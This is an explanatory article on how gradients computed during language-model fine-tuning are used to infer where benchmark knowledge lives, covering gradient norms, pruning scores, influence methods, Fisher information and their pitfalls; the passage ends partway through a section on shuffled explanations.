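# What gradients recorded during fine-tuning reveal about a language model's benchmark knowledge, and where they mislead

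## What are fine-tuning gradients, and what are they taken to show?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies the signals passing through it. Even a small model has hundreds of millions of weights. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then usually train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset (fine-tuning). Every training step produces a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the model's error on the current examples changes when that weight changes slightly.

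Training depends on gradients, but researchers also use them as evidence about the model. If the gradients for a set of history questions are large in some layers and small in others, the layers with large gradients may store the historical knowledge or compute the answers. Computing a gradient requires access to the weights, so most published work uses openly released models with roughly 0.1 to 9 billion weights. It is mostly unknown how far the findings apply to the much larger commercial models.

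### From text to loss

Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before the model processes it. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a worse prediction has a higher loss. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

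A stack of layers computes these probabilities from the input, and in nearly all current models the stack follows the transformer design. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, describes the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. The stream carries a long list of numbers at each token position, and each layer adds to these numbers in two stages.

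Attention comes first and moves information between positions, using four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each position draws on each of the others, the value matrix determines what information is passed along, and the output matrix writes the result back into the stream. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, comes next and works on each position separately. One matrix expands the list of numbers, a nonlinear function is applied to the result, and another matrix shrinks it back. Both sublayers add their output to their input instead of replacing it. This residual connection gives signals and gradients a path around every sublayer.

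### One question through one training step

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with desired answers, and the loss usually covers only the answer. For an answer of l tokens, the loss is the average of −log p over those tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the prompt and the answer so far.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answer, "Canberra", is a single token. Before the fine-tuning step, the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.2 (invented numbers), so the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61.

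Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which contains the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight in the network. It works back from the loss in a single pass, using the chain rule to compute each layer's derivatives from those of the layer after it. A matrix of weights gets a gradient matrix of the same shape. If a weight has the value 0.50 and the gradient 0.04, raising it by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.0004, so the weight should go down.

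The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, determines how far down the weight moves. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from 0.50 to 0.496. All the other weights move too, and "Canberra" becomes slightly more probable. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that under this rule, the gradients of the examples in the batch directly determine the change in the weights. The relationship is less direct in practical optimizers, so recording gradients is not the same as recording weight updates. Adam, a common choice for language models, averages gradients over recent steps and divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with small, steady gradients can move as far as one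 with large gradients.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, such as GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems usually scored by the share of correct final answers. A count of right answers has no useful derivative with respect to a weight, so researchers take the gradient of the loss on question-and-answer pairs and use it to draw conclusions about the score. But the loss can fall without changing the score, as when the training step raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.2 to 0.3 while "Sydney" remains more likely. The score is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, for familiar reasons that Barez and colleagues list: test questions leak into the pretraining text, and models reach right answers by shortcuts.

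### What researchers compute from gradients

Nobody can look at a billion derivatives directly. Researchers boil them down, and four ways of doing so account for most of the literature.

The simplest way to summarize a gradient is to measure its size in each layer. Engineers first used these sizes to diagnose training problems, because in deep networks the gradients of early layers could shrink towards zero and leave those layers almost untrained. Li, Li and Zhou (2024), in *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, computed gradients for ten models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics, commonsense and encyclopedic data. They summarized each attention matrix's gradient by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, and mostly left out the MLP weights. In their view, the pattern across layers "directly reflects how the LLMs perceive training data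 and align with it", a much stronger claim than a description of the gradients.

Other recent papers draw weaker or different conclusions from gradient size. *RoSA* (2026), a method for fine-tuning with little memory, uses short trial runs to decide which layers to train. In trial runs on Mistral-v0.1-7B and Qwen-2.5-3B, gradients spiked in one early layer, were fairly flat up to about layer 11, and were larger in the middle and upper layers. The method therefore freezes a block of early layers. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) divides the gradient norm of the feed-forward sublayers by that of attention. In pretraining, this ratio fell as training contexts grew longer, and the paper interprets this as gradient pressure shifting towards attention. The next section explains what gradient sizes measure mathematically.

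Scoring each weight has an older origin in pruning, the removal of weights to make a network smaller. Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla defined the saliency of a weight in *Optimal Brain Damage* as the change in training error caused by deleting it. Measuring this by deleting every weight separately would take far too long, so they estimated it. At the end of training, the network is near a minimum of the error, where the gradient is about zero, so they dropped the gradient term and used the curvature term, which is half the second derivative times the square of the weight. On a digit-reading network with 2,578 free parameters, the estimate matched the actual increase in error until they had removed about 800 parameters, after which it became inaccurate.

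Later pruning work used the gradient again. Molchanov and colleagues' *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) multiplied the gradient by the signal passing through a unit, mainly because second derivatives take a lot of computation. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this choice odd, given the earlier argument for ignoring the gradient. It reports the defence that although the gradient may average close to zero, it varies, and the expected change in loss follows that variation. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), a follow-up from the same group, found that in image networks a first-order estimate agreed well with the damage from actually removing neurons.

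For a single weight, the first-order estimate gives the gradient-times-weight score, which is the absolute value of the product. For the example weight, that is 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.02. Because the gradient is positive, setting the weight to zero should lower the loss by about 0.02. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a weight that interferes with the right answer scores as high as one that supports it. Le Cun and colleagues' reason for dropping the gradient term does not apply at the start of fine-tuning, because the model is not at a minimum of its new loss.

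Pruning scores, which are used to decide what to remove from a network, can also help explain what remains. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses them to find the parts of an image network that together compute a chosen feature. The scores are also used to prune transformers, and *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) tries to reduce the computation and memory needed for the gradients. A method called Benchmark Profiling uses a score for each weight to study which abilities a benchmark requires.

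Comparing two examples' gradients can help estimate how training on one affects a model's prediction on the other. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how a prediction would differ if one training example had been missing. Retraining without each example is too slow, so they adapted influence functions, a tool from robust statistics. These estimate the effect from the gradients of the training example and the example being predicted, together with the curvature of the training loss. For a simple digit classifier, the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applied the method to language tasks, where a positive score means that removing the training example should make the model less confident in its prediction.

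*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a method that does not use curvature. A plain gradient descent step on example A moves the weights by −η·g(A), where g(A) is the gradient on A and η is the learning rate. To first order, this changes the loss on example B by −η·g(A)·g(B), with a dot product between the two gradients. If the gradients point the same way, training on A lowers the loss on B. TracIn adds up these products over copies of the model saved during training. LESS, a version for fine-tuning, compares only the gradients' directions, because their sizes depend on answer length and would distort the ranking. According to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026), LESS then keeps the top 5 per cent of the pool for training.

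Saliency for input words differs from the rest only in that the derivative is taken with respect to the input, while the weights stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a single backward pass to rank the pixels of a photograph by how strongly the score for a class such as "dog" responded to each. Although the network was trained without object locations, the resulting maps achieved a 46.4 per cent error rate in a localization contest, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. In a language model, the same calculation uses the numbers that represent each input token, and could give a rough idea of whether "capital" or "Australia" influenced the answer more. Barez and colleagues regard such maps as useful for a first look, since they indicate which inputs matter but not what the network does with them.

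### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on capital cities and finds the largest gradients in layer 20. The claim that layer 20 "encodes" the capitals could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

A large gradient at layer 20 could mean that the loss is more sensitive to small changes in that layer's weights than to equally small changes elsewhere. The gradient is direct evidence of this sensitivity at the current weights, for the examples and loss used to compute it. Changing the weights slightly and measuring the loss again can confirm it.

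One possible reading is that training changes the model at layer 20. Checking this requires comparing the weights before and after training, because the optimizer transforms the gradient before updating the weights. To show that the change affects the model's answers about capitals, a researcher would also have to restore the old weights in that layer and see whether the new answers disappear.

It could also mean that the model stores the capitals at layer 20, but this is much harder to establish. A model that already gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01 and almost no gradient on that question, though it presumably stores the fact somewhere. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) separates acquiring facts in pretraining from extracting them after fine-tuning, and examines why fine-tuning on some facts can unlock others the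 model had already learned. When this happens, the gradients could mark where the model learns to respond to a question format, and the facts could be stored elsewhere.

Good evidence that the part stores these facts would probably include two results. Removing the part should make the model lose the facts but keep most of its other abilities, and moving the part into a model without the facts should transfer them. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) attempts something close to the transfer test for facts learned in fine-tuning. During generation, it replaces small subsets of a pretrained model's weights with their fine-tuned counterparts, and it identifies two pathways by which the model retrieves the new facts.

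Finally, the sentence could mean that the model uses layer 20 when it answers. Researchers can test this by changing the layer's output while the model is answering, for instance by zeroing it (an ablation) or replacing it with the output from another prompt. But a part of the model can be needed for an answer without storing the fact. Zeroing the matrix that turns the last layer's output into token probabilities would ruin every answer about capitals, yet nobody would conclude that the capitals are stored there. A model may also store a fact that it doesn't use when a question is worded a particular way. Barez and colleagues further warn that transformers often hold the same information in several places, so a part that has a strong effect in these tests may be only a small piece of the mechanism.

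In a set of toy experiments from 2023, researchers trained three-layer language models from scratch on Wikipedia text with plain gradient descent. They recorded how much each training example moved each weight outside the token-embedding matrices, which produced about 882 gigabytes of data. They kept the thousand largest shifts at every step and looked for words that were unusually common in the examples responsible. Passages containing "war" sharply shifted the weights of one neuron in the last layer. When the researchers zeroed that neuron, the prediction flipped in 56 per cent of the cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after the change. In the examples they printed, the prediction flipped to "war", so the neuron seems to have been suppressing that prediction. The neuron's activations alone had not singled it out.

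So here a record of change led to a part that the model did use, but the method did not always work. Of the 46 neurons it picked out, 23 showed at least a light connection to specific words, and all 23 were in the last of the three layers. Zeroing one first-layer neuron altered the predictions for 330 different tokens, only eight of which the gradient record had flagged.

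## What does the size of a gradient measure?

The norm of a layer's gradient is the steepest slope of the loss at the layer's current weights. If the weights shift by a small amount, the loss changes by roughly the dot product of the gradient and the shift. For a shift of a given length, this change is largest when the shift points along the gradient, and it then equals the norm times the length. For a layer with two weights and the gradient (3, 4), the norm is 5, so a shift of length 0.01 changes the loss by at most about 0.05. The norm is a poor guide to the effect of larger shifts.

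*GRASS* (Tian, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a fine-tuning method built on this approximation. To save memory, the method trains two layers at a time, and it picks layers with large recent gradient norms more often. Averaged over six arithmetic benchmarks, it scored 34.2 per cent with TinyLlama, 60.7 with Gemma-2B and 59.6 with LLaMA2-7B. LISA, a method that picks layers uniformly at random, scored 33.6, 56.5 and 56.6. When Tian and colleagues measured the norms only once, at the start, their method scored 30.7, 59.0 and 56.6, which is worse than LISA for TinyLlama, better for Gemma-2B and equal for LLaMA2-7B. The methods also used different learning rates and switched layers at different intervals, so the comparison with LISA doesn't isolate the effect of how layers are picked. Still, the norms at the start of fine-tuning seem an unreliable guide even to which layers are worth training.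 Tian and colleagues write that their measure is "not a complete or causal measure of layer importance".

The size of a gradient also depends on how it is measured. Suppose one layer has 4 million weights, each with a gradient of 0.001, and another has 1 million, each with a gradient of 0.0015. The larger layer has the larger norm (2 against 1.5), but the smaller layer has the larger gradient per weight. Tian and colleagues correct for the number of weights, which would reverse the ranking here. The nuclear norm that Li and colleagues used for attention matrices also depends on how many directions the gradient spreads over. If one gradient matrix has a single singular value of 2 and another has four singular values of 1, both have an ordinary norm of 2, but their nuclear norms are 2 and 4.

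### Predicted minus actual

The last step of a language model turns a score z_k for each token k into a probability p_k, which is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over the whole vocabulary. If c is the correct token, the loss is −log p_c, which equals −z_c plus the logarithm of that sum. The derivative of the loss with respect to z_k is p_k for every wrong token and p_c − 1 for the correct one. In both cases this is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others.

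In the Australia example, the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.2 and "Sydney" 0.6. The derivative is −0.8 at the output for "Canberra" and 0.6 at the output for "Sydney", and the derivatives for the other tokens add up to 0.2. If the model had given "Canberra" a probability of 0.99, the derivative at its output would have been −0.01, and with a probability of 0.05 it would have been −0.95.

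Backpropagation carries these differences, or residuals, to every weight in the network. The gradient for a weight w is the sum over tokens k of (p_k − target_k) × ∂z_k/∂w, so it depends on both how wrong the prediction is and how strongly the weight affects the scores. Suppose two facts depend equally strongly on a weight, and the model has only one rival answer for each. The fact whose right answer has probability 0.05 then produces a gradient 95 times as large as the fact whose right answer has probability 0.99. A well-known fact therefore produces a small gradient even in weights the model uses to produce it. As fine-tuning raises the probability of the right answer, the gradient usually shrinks, but this isn't evidence that the model has stopped using those weights.

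The link between gradient size and prediction error matters most when researchers compare datasets. A set of history questions may give larger gradients than a set of geography questions because the model predicts the history answers less well. Comparing questions whose answers have similar probabilities under the model would remove much of this difference.

The size of the residuals has less effect on comparisons between layers. For a single token, the same residuals feed into every layer's gradient, so halving them all halves every gradient and leaves the pattern across layers unchanged. Over a whole dataset, though, badly predicted tokens dominate the pattern. If the model gives 99 correct tokens a probability of 0.99 each, the residuals at those tokens' outputs add up to 0.99 in size. One correct token with a probability of 0.05 contributes almost as much, 0.95. If the study squares the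 gradients before adding them, that token outweighs the other 99 by about 91 to 1. A layer profile computed on a benchmark that the model mostly knows could therefore mainly reflect a few questions it gets wrong, or a few awkward words in the answers.

### Estimating what removal would do

The gradient-times-weight score tries to get from small changes to removal. It comes from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. For a weight w with gradient g and second derivative h, changing the weight by δ gives

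L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gδ + ½hδ².

Removing the weight means setting it to zero, so δ = −w, and the change in loss is approximately −gw + ½hw². Dropping the curvature term and taking the absolute value gives the score, |gw|. This assumes that the slope stays about the same between w and zero, which is a strong assumption when the weight is large.

The loss ½(w − 1)² has its minimum at w = 1. At w = 2 the gradient is 1, so the first-order estimate is that removing the weight (setting it to 0) lowers the loss by 2. But the loss is 0.5 at both w = 2 and w = 0, so removal changes nothing. At w = 1 the gradient is zero, so the estimated change is also zero, but removing the weight raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. Adding the curvature term corrects both errors exactly because this loss is quadratic.

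Curvature at the current point doesn't help when the function is flat there and drops only farther away. One example is f = min(1, a + b), where a and b are signals that each support an answer. At a = b = 1, a + b is 2, so small changes to a and b leave f at 1, and all first and second derivatives are zero. Yet removing both signals takes f from 1 to 0.

This example combines two problems, saturation and redundancy. Saturation means that the output has stopped responding to further input, which can happen even with a single signal. For example, min(1, a) has a gradient of zero at a = 3, but removing a takes the output to zero, so ablation reveals a dependence that the gradient doesn't. Redundancy means that either signal is enough without the other. With a = b = 1, removing only one of them leaves f at 1, so the experimenter has to remove both together to find the dependence. Since transformers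 often hold the same information in several places, as Barez and colleagues warn, a part could matter even if its gradient score is low and ablating it alone does no harm.

Saturation can occur in many parts of a transformer. For example, when an attention head already gives one position a weight of 0.999, small changes in the query or key matrix barely change the head's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call gradient-based importance "inherently local" for this sort of reason. They argue that averaging over many inputs doesn't solve the problem, because each gradient in the average is still local.

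Li and Janson also show that the effect of removing part of a model depends on what replaces it. Zero may be a value that the rest of the model never received in training, so it can do damage beyond deleting information. They therefore searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. They tested it on GPT-2-small, using sentences in which the model has to supply the right one of two names. For the median component, the loss from this replacement was 11.1 per cent of the loss from zeroing and 33.0 per cent of the loss from substituting the component's average output. These experiments removed the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, not individual weights. But the gradient-times-weight score also estimates the effect of zeroing, so even a perfect estimate might exaggerate how much the model needs a weight's information.

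### One model, many sets of weights

Different weights can define the same function but have gradients of different sizes. For example, a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v computes the same function with u = 1, v = 4 as with u = 2, v = 2. At an input of 1, the derivative of the output with respect to u is v, and the derivative with respect to v is u, so the gradient is (4, 1) in the first version and (2, 2) in the second. Someone who ranked the layers by gradient size would conclude that the first layer matters four times as much as the second in one version, and that they matter equally in the other. The product of gradient and weight is 4 for both weights in both versions.

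Transformers allow the same exchange. Doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves the attention scores unchanged, provided any biases are scaled with their matrices. The query gradient is then halved and the key gradient doubled. A finding that key matrices have larger gradients than query matrices could therefore partly reflect how pretraining divided the scale between them. Comparisons of two datasets on the same matrix of the same model are unaffected, because the rescaling changes both datasets' gradients by the same factor.

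Normalization layers create a stronger form of this freedom. They divide a list of numbers by a measure of its size, so multiplying the whole list by 2 doesn't change the result. If a weight matrix W feeds directly into such a layer, then L(cW) = L(W) for any positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to W shows that the gradient at cW is 1/c times the gradient at W, so doubling the weights halves the gradient without changing the function. Differentiating with respect to c instead shows that the products of each weight and its gradient add up to zero.

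For example, suppose a layer with weights 3 and 4 turns an input of 1 into the pair (3, 4). A normalization then scales the pair to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8), and the output is the first number, 0.6.

| Weights | Output | Gradient | Gradient × weight | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | (0.128, −0.096) | (0.384, −0.384) | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 0.6 | (0.064, −0.048) | (0.384, −0.384) | 0 |

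To estimate the effect of removing both weights to first order, we multiply each weight by its gradient and add the products. The sum is zero, so the estimate predicts no change, but removing both weights would actually leave the normalization with only zeros. The absolute values of the products add up to 0.768, so whether this layer looks irrelevant or important depends on whether we add the signed products or their absolute values.

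The invariance is exact in the small digit classifier used in *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (2026), which has no biases in its hidden layers and a bare normalization after each one. *Nora* (2026), an optimizer, relies on the same property in larger networks and discards the part of each update that only stretches or shrinks the weights. In *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, a preliminary report on another optimizer, Li (2026) derives the 1/c rule but warns that transformers follow it only approximately because of biases, residual connections and an unnormalized last layer.

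The residual connection is probably the main obstacle to scale invariance. In the usual design, each sublayer normalizes the residual stream at its input. The output of a matrix that writes into the stream is normalized together with what other layers have written, so doubling that one matrix changes the mixture. Li measured the cosine between weights and gradients in a small GPT-style model and found that the average over 24 matrices was 0.0000 in one training run and −0.0003 in another. Exact invariance would give zero, but two unrelated directions in a matrix with hundreds of thousands of entries also have a cosine of only about 0.001 to 0.003, so the result hardly separates invariance from chance.

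Gradient-times-weight scores don't change under rescaling, but they can change under rotation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how, in a transformer with a suitable form of RMSNorm, the axes of the residual stream can be rotated and the surrounding matrices adjusted without changing the function. Suppose two weights are (1, 1) with a gradient of (1, −1). The scores are 1 and 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the weights into (1.41, 0) and the gradient into (0, −1.41), so both scores become zero. The norm of the gradient is 1.41 before and after. A ranking of individual weights by score therefore depends partly on the axes that training produced. Those axes may well be meaningful, since optimizers such as Adam treat each coordinate separately, but this is an assumption that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

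### Scores with a fixed total

In simple networks, the architecture determines the sum of a layer's gradient-times-weight products. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) found this in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* while investigating why pruning sometimes failed. Methods that scored an untrained network's weights by their gradients sometimes removed a whole layer while many weights remained elsewhere, leaving the network untrainable.

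Their theorem concerns feedforward networks whose activation function φ satisfies φ(z) = φ′(z)z, such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At any hidden neuron in such a network, the signed products of gradient and weight add up to the same total over the incoming weights, including the bias, as over the outgoing weights.

To prove this, let z be the neuron's total input and R the quantity whose gradient we take. The gradient of an incoming weight is ∂R/∂z times the signal that arrives through it. Multiplying each gradient by its weight and summing over the incoming weights gives (∂R/∂z)z, because the weighted signals add up to z. The same steps for the outgoing weights give (∂R/∂φ)φ(z). By the chain rule, ∂R/∂z = (∂R/∂φ)φ′(z), so the condition on φ makes the two sums equal.

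Suppose a network has an input of 1 and two hidden ReLU neurons, with incoming weights 2 and 3 and outgoing weights 0.5 and −1. The output is 1 − 3 = −2. The gradients of the output are 0.5 and −1 for the incoming weights, and 2 and 3 for the outgoing weights. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 1 and −3 in both layers, with a sum of −2. Judged by gradient norms, which are 1.1 and 3.6, the second layer would seem more than three times as important as the first.

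Applying the result neuron by neuron extends it to any set of weights that exactly separates the input from the output. In a fully connected network without biases, each layer is such a set, so the products add up to the same total in every layer. The average product per weight is therefore inversely proportional to the number of weights in the layer, whatever the data. If the total is 0.6, a layer of 100,000 weights averages 0.000006 and a layer of a million averages a tenth of that. This explains the pruning failure. The largest layer has the lowest average score, so a method that removes the weights with the lowest scores empties that layer first. The theorem covers only signed products, but Tanaka and colleagues found nearly the same dependence on layer size for absolute gradient-times-weight scores in VGG-19, an image network.

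Transformers break several of the assumptions. Residual connections let the signal bypass a sublayer, so the sublayer's weights no longer separate input from output, and the totals can differ between layers. For example, suppose one block adds 1 to a signal of 1, and a second block adds a tenth of what it receives, each using two weights and a ReLU. The output is 2.2. Each weight times its gradient is 1.1 in the first block and 0.2 in the second. Here the difference between blocks does reflect how much each contributes to the output. Normalization is a further complication. Tanaka and colleagues show that with batch normalization, an older kind used in image networks, the incoming products add up to zero and no longer match the outgoing sum. In their VGG-19 tests, however, the absolute scores were still inversely related to layer size.

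Part of the law still holds inside a transformer's sublayers. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) looked for quantities that stay constant during gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In each attention head, the difference between the squared norms of the query and key matrices stays constant, as does the difference for the value and output matrices. In a ReLU feed-forward sublayer, the same is true of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Under this kind of training, a matrix's squared norm changes at a rate of −2 times the sum of its gradient-times-weight products, so if the difference between two squared norms stays constant, the two sums must be equal. That equality concerns the gradients at a single moment, so it holds whichever optimizer the researcher uses, but the difference between the norms stays constant only under something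 close to plain gradient descent.

The laws have been shown to hold only within a sublayer. For image networks with residual connections, Marcotte and colleagues prove that no such law depends only on the last matrix of one block and the first matrix of the next. They leave normalization layers out of their transformer results and don't know whether multi-head attention has additional laws. Many current models replace ReLU with smooth activation functions, which don't satisfy Tanaka and colleagues' condition. But in the common gated design, where one matrix's output multiplies another's, the ungated matrix and the output matrix still form a matching pair, since doubling the first and halving the second leaves the sublayer's output unchanged.

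Even this limited version can mislead when used to compare matrices of different sizes. In Mistral-7B, several query heads share each key head, so the query matrix has four times as many weights as the key matrix. The signed products add up to the same total in both, so the average per weight is four times as large in the key matrix for every question on every benchmark. A study that reported average signed scores would find key weights "more important" than query weights only because the key matrix is smaller.

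### Averages that cancel

Training normally produces one gradient for a whole batch, the average of the gradients of its examples. The norm of this average can be much smaller than the average of the examples' norms. If one question has the gradient (3, 4) in some layer and another has (−3, −4), the norm of the average is 0 and the average of the norms is 5. The layer is sensitive to both questions, but their gradients point in opposite directions and cancel.

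The gradients of different examples are rarely exact opposites, but they usually cancel in part. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have a norm of 5, but their average, (3, 0), has a norm of only 3. A formula in Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, implies that the mean squared norm equals the squared norm of the mean plus the total variance of the gradients, here 25 = 9 + 16. The first term measures what the gradients have in common, and the variance measures how much they differ.

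For questions about stored knowledge, the part of the gradient specific to each question may be the more interesting part. Suppose a layer stores fifty capitals, each in a different pattern of weights, and the gradients for the fifty questions are equal in size but point in unrelated directions. The norm of their average is then about a seventh of the norm for one question. A layer that only learns the answer format would receive nearly the same gradient from every question, so averaging would barely reduce its norm. In a batch average, the format layer could therefore look about seven times as important as the layer with the facts, even if each question gives both layers gradients of equal size.

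Any such measurement should therefore be reported with its batch size. Tian and colleagues took the norm of the gradient for each batch of four or eight examples and averaged those norms over training steps, so gradients from different examples could cancel within a batch but not between batches. Gradients from different tokens also cancel within a single example, because the loss averages over the tokens of the answer. This is one way that response length affects gradient size.

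### Two versions of Fisher information

Squaring each example's gradient before averaging avoids the cancellation. Researchers often call the result Fisher information, but when the answers come from the dataset, it is properly called the empirical Fisher. The Fisher information for a single weight is the average squared derivative of log p over answers drawn from the model's own predicted distribution. It measures how much the model's predictions shift when the weight changes slightly. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) warned that the two quantities differ in "subtle but very important ways". Kunstner and colleagues point out that the empirical Fisher isn't a sample-based estimate of the Fisher information, because its answers aren't drawn from the model's predicted distribution.

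Suppose a question has only two answers, and a single score determines the probability p of the right one. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score has size 1 − p if the loss is computed on the right answer and p if it is computed on the wrong one. The empirical Fisher for the score is the squared derivative for the right answer, (1 − p)². The true Fisher is the average of the squared derivatives for both answers, weighted by the model's probabilities, which gives p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

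| Probability of the right answer | Size of the gradient | Empirical Fisher | True Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

The empirical Fisher is about 9,000 times as large for the question the model gets wrong as for the one it knows. The true Fisher differs by a factor of about five. If a researcher used the empirical version to find the weights responsible for a model's knowledge, nearly all of the evidence would come from questions the model can't answer.

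The empirical and true Fisher agree when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs in the data. If the dataset gave the expected answer to the 0.99 question 99 times in 100 and the other answer once, the empirical average would be 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099. Kunstner and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold in practice, because it requires both a correct model and enough data relative to the model's size. Factual benchmarks usually violate it because each question has a fixed answer. Australia's capital is always Canberra, so a model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 has an empirical Fisher of 0.04 and a true Fisher of 0.16 in the two-answer case.

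Computing the true version needn't take longer. Kunstner and colleagues note that one can sample a single answer from the model's predictions and backpropagate from that instead of the dataset's answer. For a language model, this means sampling a token at each position of the answer while keeping the preceding text fixed.

The true Fisher still nearly vanishes for facts that the model knows very well, so it can miss them. In least-squares regression, the true Fisher doesn't depend on the size of the residual, and Kunstner and colleagues use that case to show how the empirical Fisher vanishes while the true one remains. With a language model's cross-entropy loss, both shrink as the model becomes certain, but the true Fisher shrinks more slowly. In the two-answer example, it falls to about 0.0001 at a probability of 0.9999, while the empirical Fisher reaches that value at 0.99.

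## Do gradients tell reasoning from short answers?

A benchmark question can test recall or require several steps of reasoning. If reasoning produced distinctive gradients, researchers could use them to tell which kind of question a benchmark contains. Li and colleagues report such a difference in their study of "fast" and "slow" thinking. Training on bare answers produced large gradients that varied sharply from layer to layer, while training on answers with a detailed chain of thought (written intermediate steps) produced small gradients of similar size in every layer. But the detailed answers were also hundreds of tokens longer, and the loss averages over tokens, so length may explain some of the difference.

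### One question, three lengths of answer

Li and colleagues studied five base models (Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and the instruction-tuned version of each. They drew 500 random examples for each task and used Wikipedia passages as a comparison without reasoning.

AQuA, one of the mathematics benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice word problems. In one, a 600-metre train passes a signal post in 40 seconds, and the model has to work out how long the train takes to cross a 3-kilometre bridge. The bare answer is "(A)". The dataset's short explanation calculates the speed and then the time in two lines. For the detailed version, GPT-4o wrote the same calculation in four numbered steps with a commentary. Across the AQuA sample, the three versions average 3, 60 and 547 tokens.

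Li and colleagues computed the loss on each kind of answer and backpropagated it through the models' released weights. They did not fine-tune any of the models, although the study's title refers to layers "when trained". The gradients therefore measure how the loss would respond to small changes in the weights before the first training step. Li and colleagues suggest that large, uneven gradients might make training unstable, but testing this would require a training run, and the result would also depend on the optimizer.

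To summarize how much the gradients vary between layers, they take the nuclear norm of an attention matrix's gradient in each layer and average the absolute differences between neighbouring layers. If s_i is the nuclear norm in layer i and the model has N layers, the mean absolute difference is

MAD = (|s_2 − s_1| + |s_3 − s_2| + … + |s_N − s_(N−1)|) / (N − 1).

For example, norms of 10, 30, 20 and 20 have differences of 20, 10 and 0, so the MAD is 10. The values for Qwen2-1.5B on AQuA were as follows.

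| Answer | Average tokens | Query | Key | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 3 | 4.42 | 7.06 | 17.32 | 12.91 |
| Short explanation | 60 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 2.36 | 1.97 |
| Detailed explanation | 547 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For the value matrices, the MAD fell by a factor of 27 between the bare answers and the detailed explanations. On ECQA, a commonsense benchmark, it fell from 27.40 to 4.01 and then to 0.82.

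The MAD depends on both the size of the gradients and the shape of their profile across layers. Dividing all four norms in the example by 10 gives 1, 3, 2 and 2, which lowers the MAD to 1 without changing the profile's shape. A low MAD can therefore mean that the norms have become more alike across layers, or only that all the gradients have shrunk.

Dividing the MAD in the early layers by the MAD in the last layers removes the overall scale. For the value matrices on AQuA, this ratio fell from 9.5 for bare answers to 5.9 for short explanations and 3.5 for detailed ones, so the shape of the profile across layers changed. On GSM8K the ratio hardly changed, going from 4.5 to 4.2 and 4.1. For the Wikipedia passages it was between 3.1 and 3.7. By this measure, detailed reasoning has about the same profile as these passages, and the very short answers are the unusual case.

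### Wrong answers and shuffled explanations

Li and colleagues also tested whether gradients can reveal that a response doesn't fit its question. They swapped the short answers between questions so that every question had a wrong one. They split the explanations into sentences and shuffled these across the dataset, which left each sentence intact but destroyed the argument. They reasoned that a response that conflicts with the model's existing knowledge should be harder to learn, and so produce a larger gradient.

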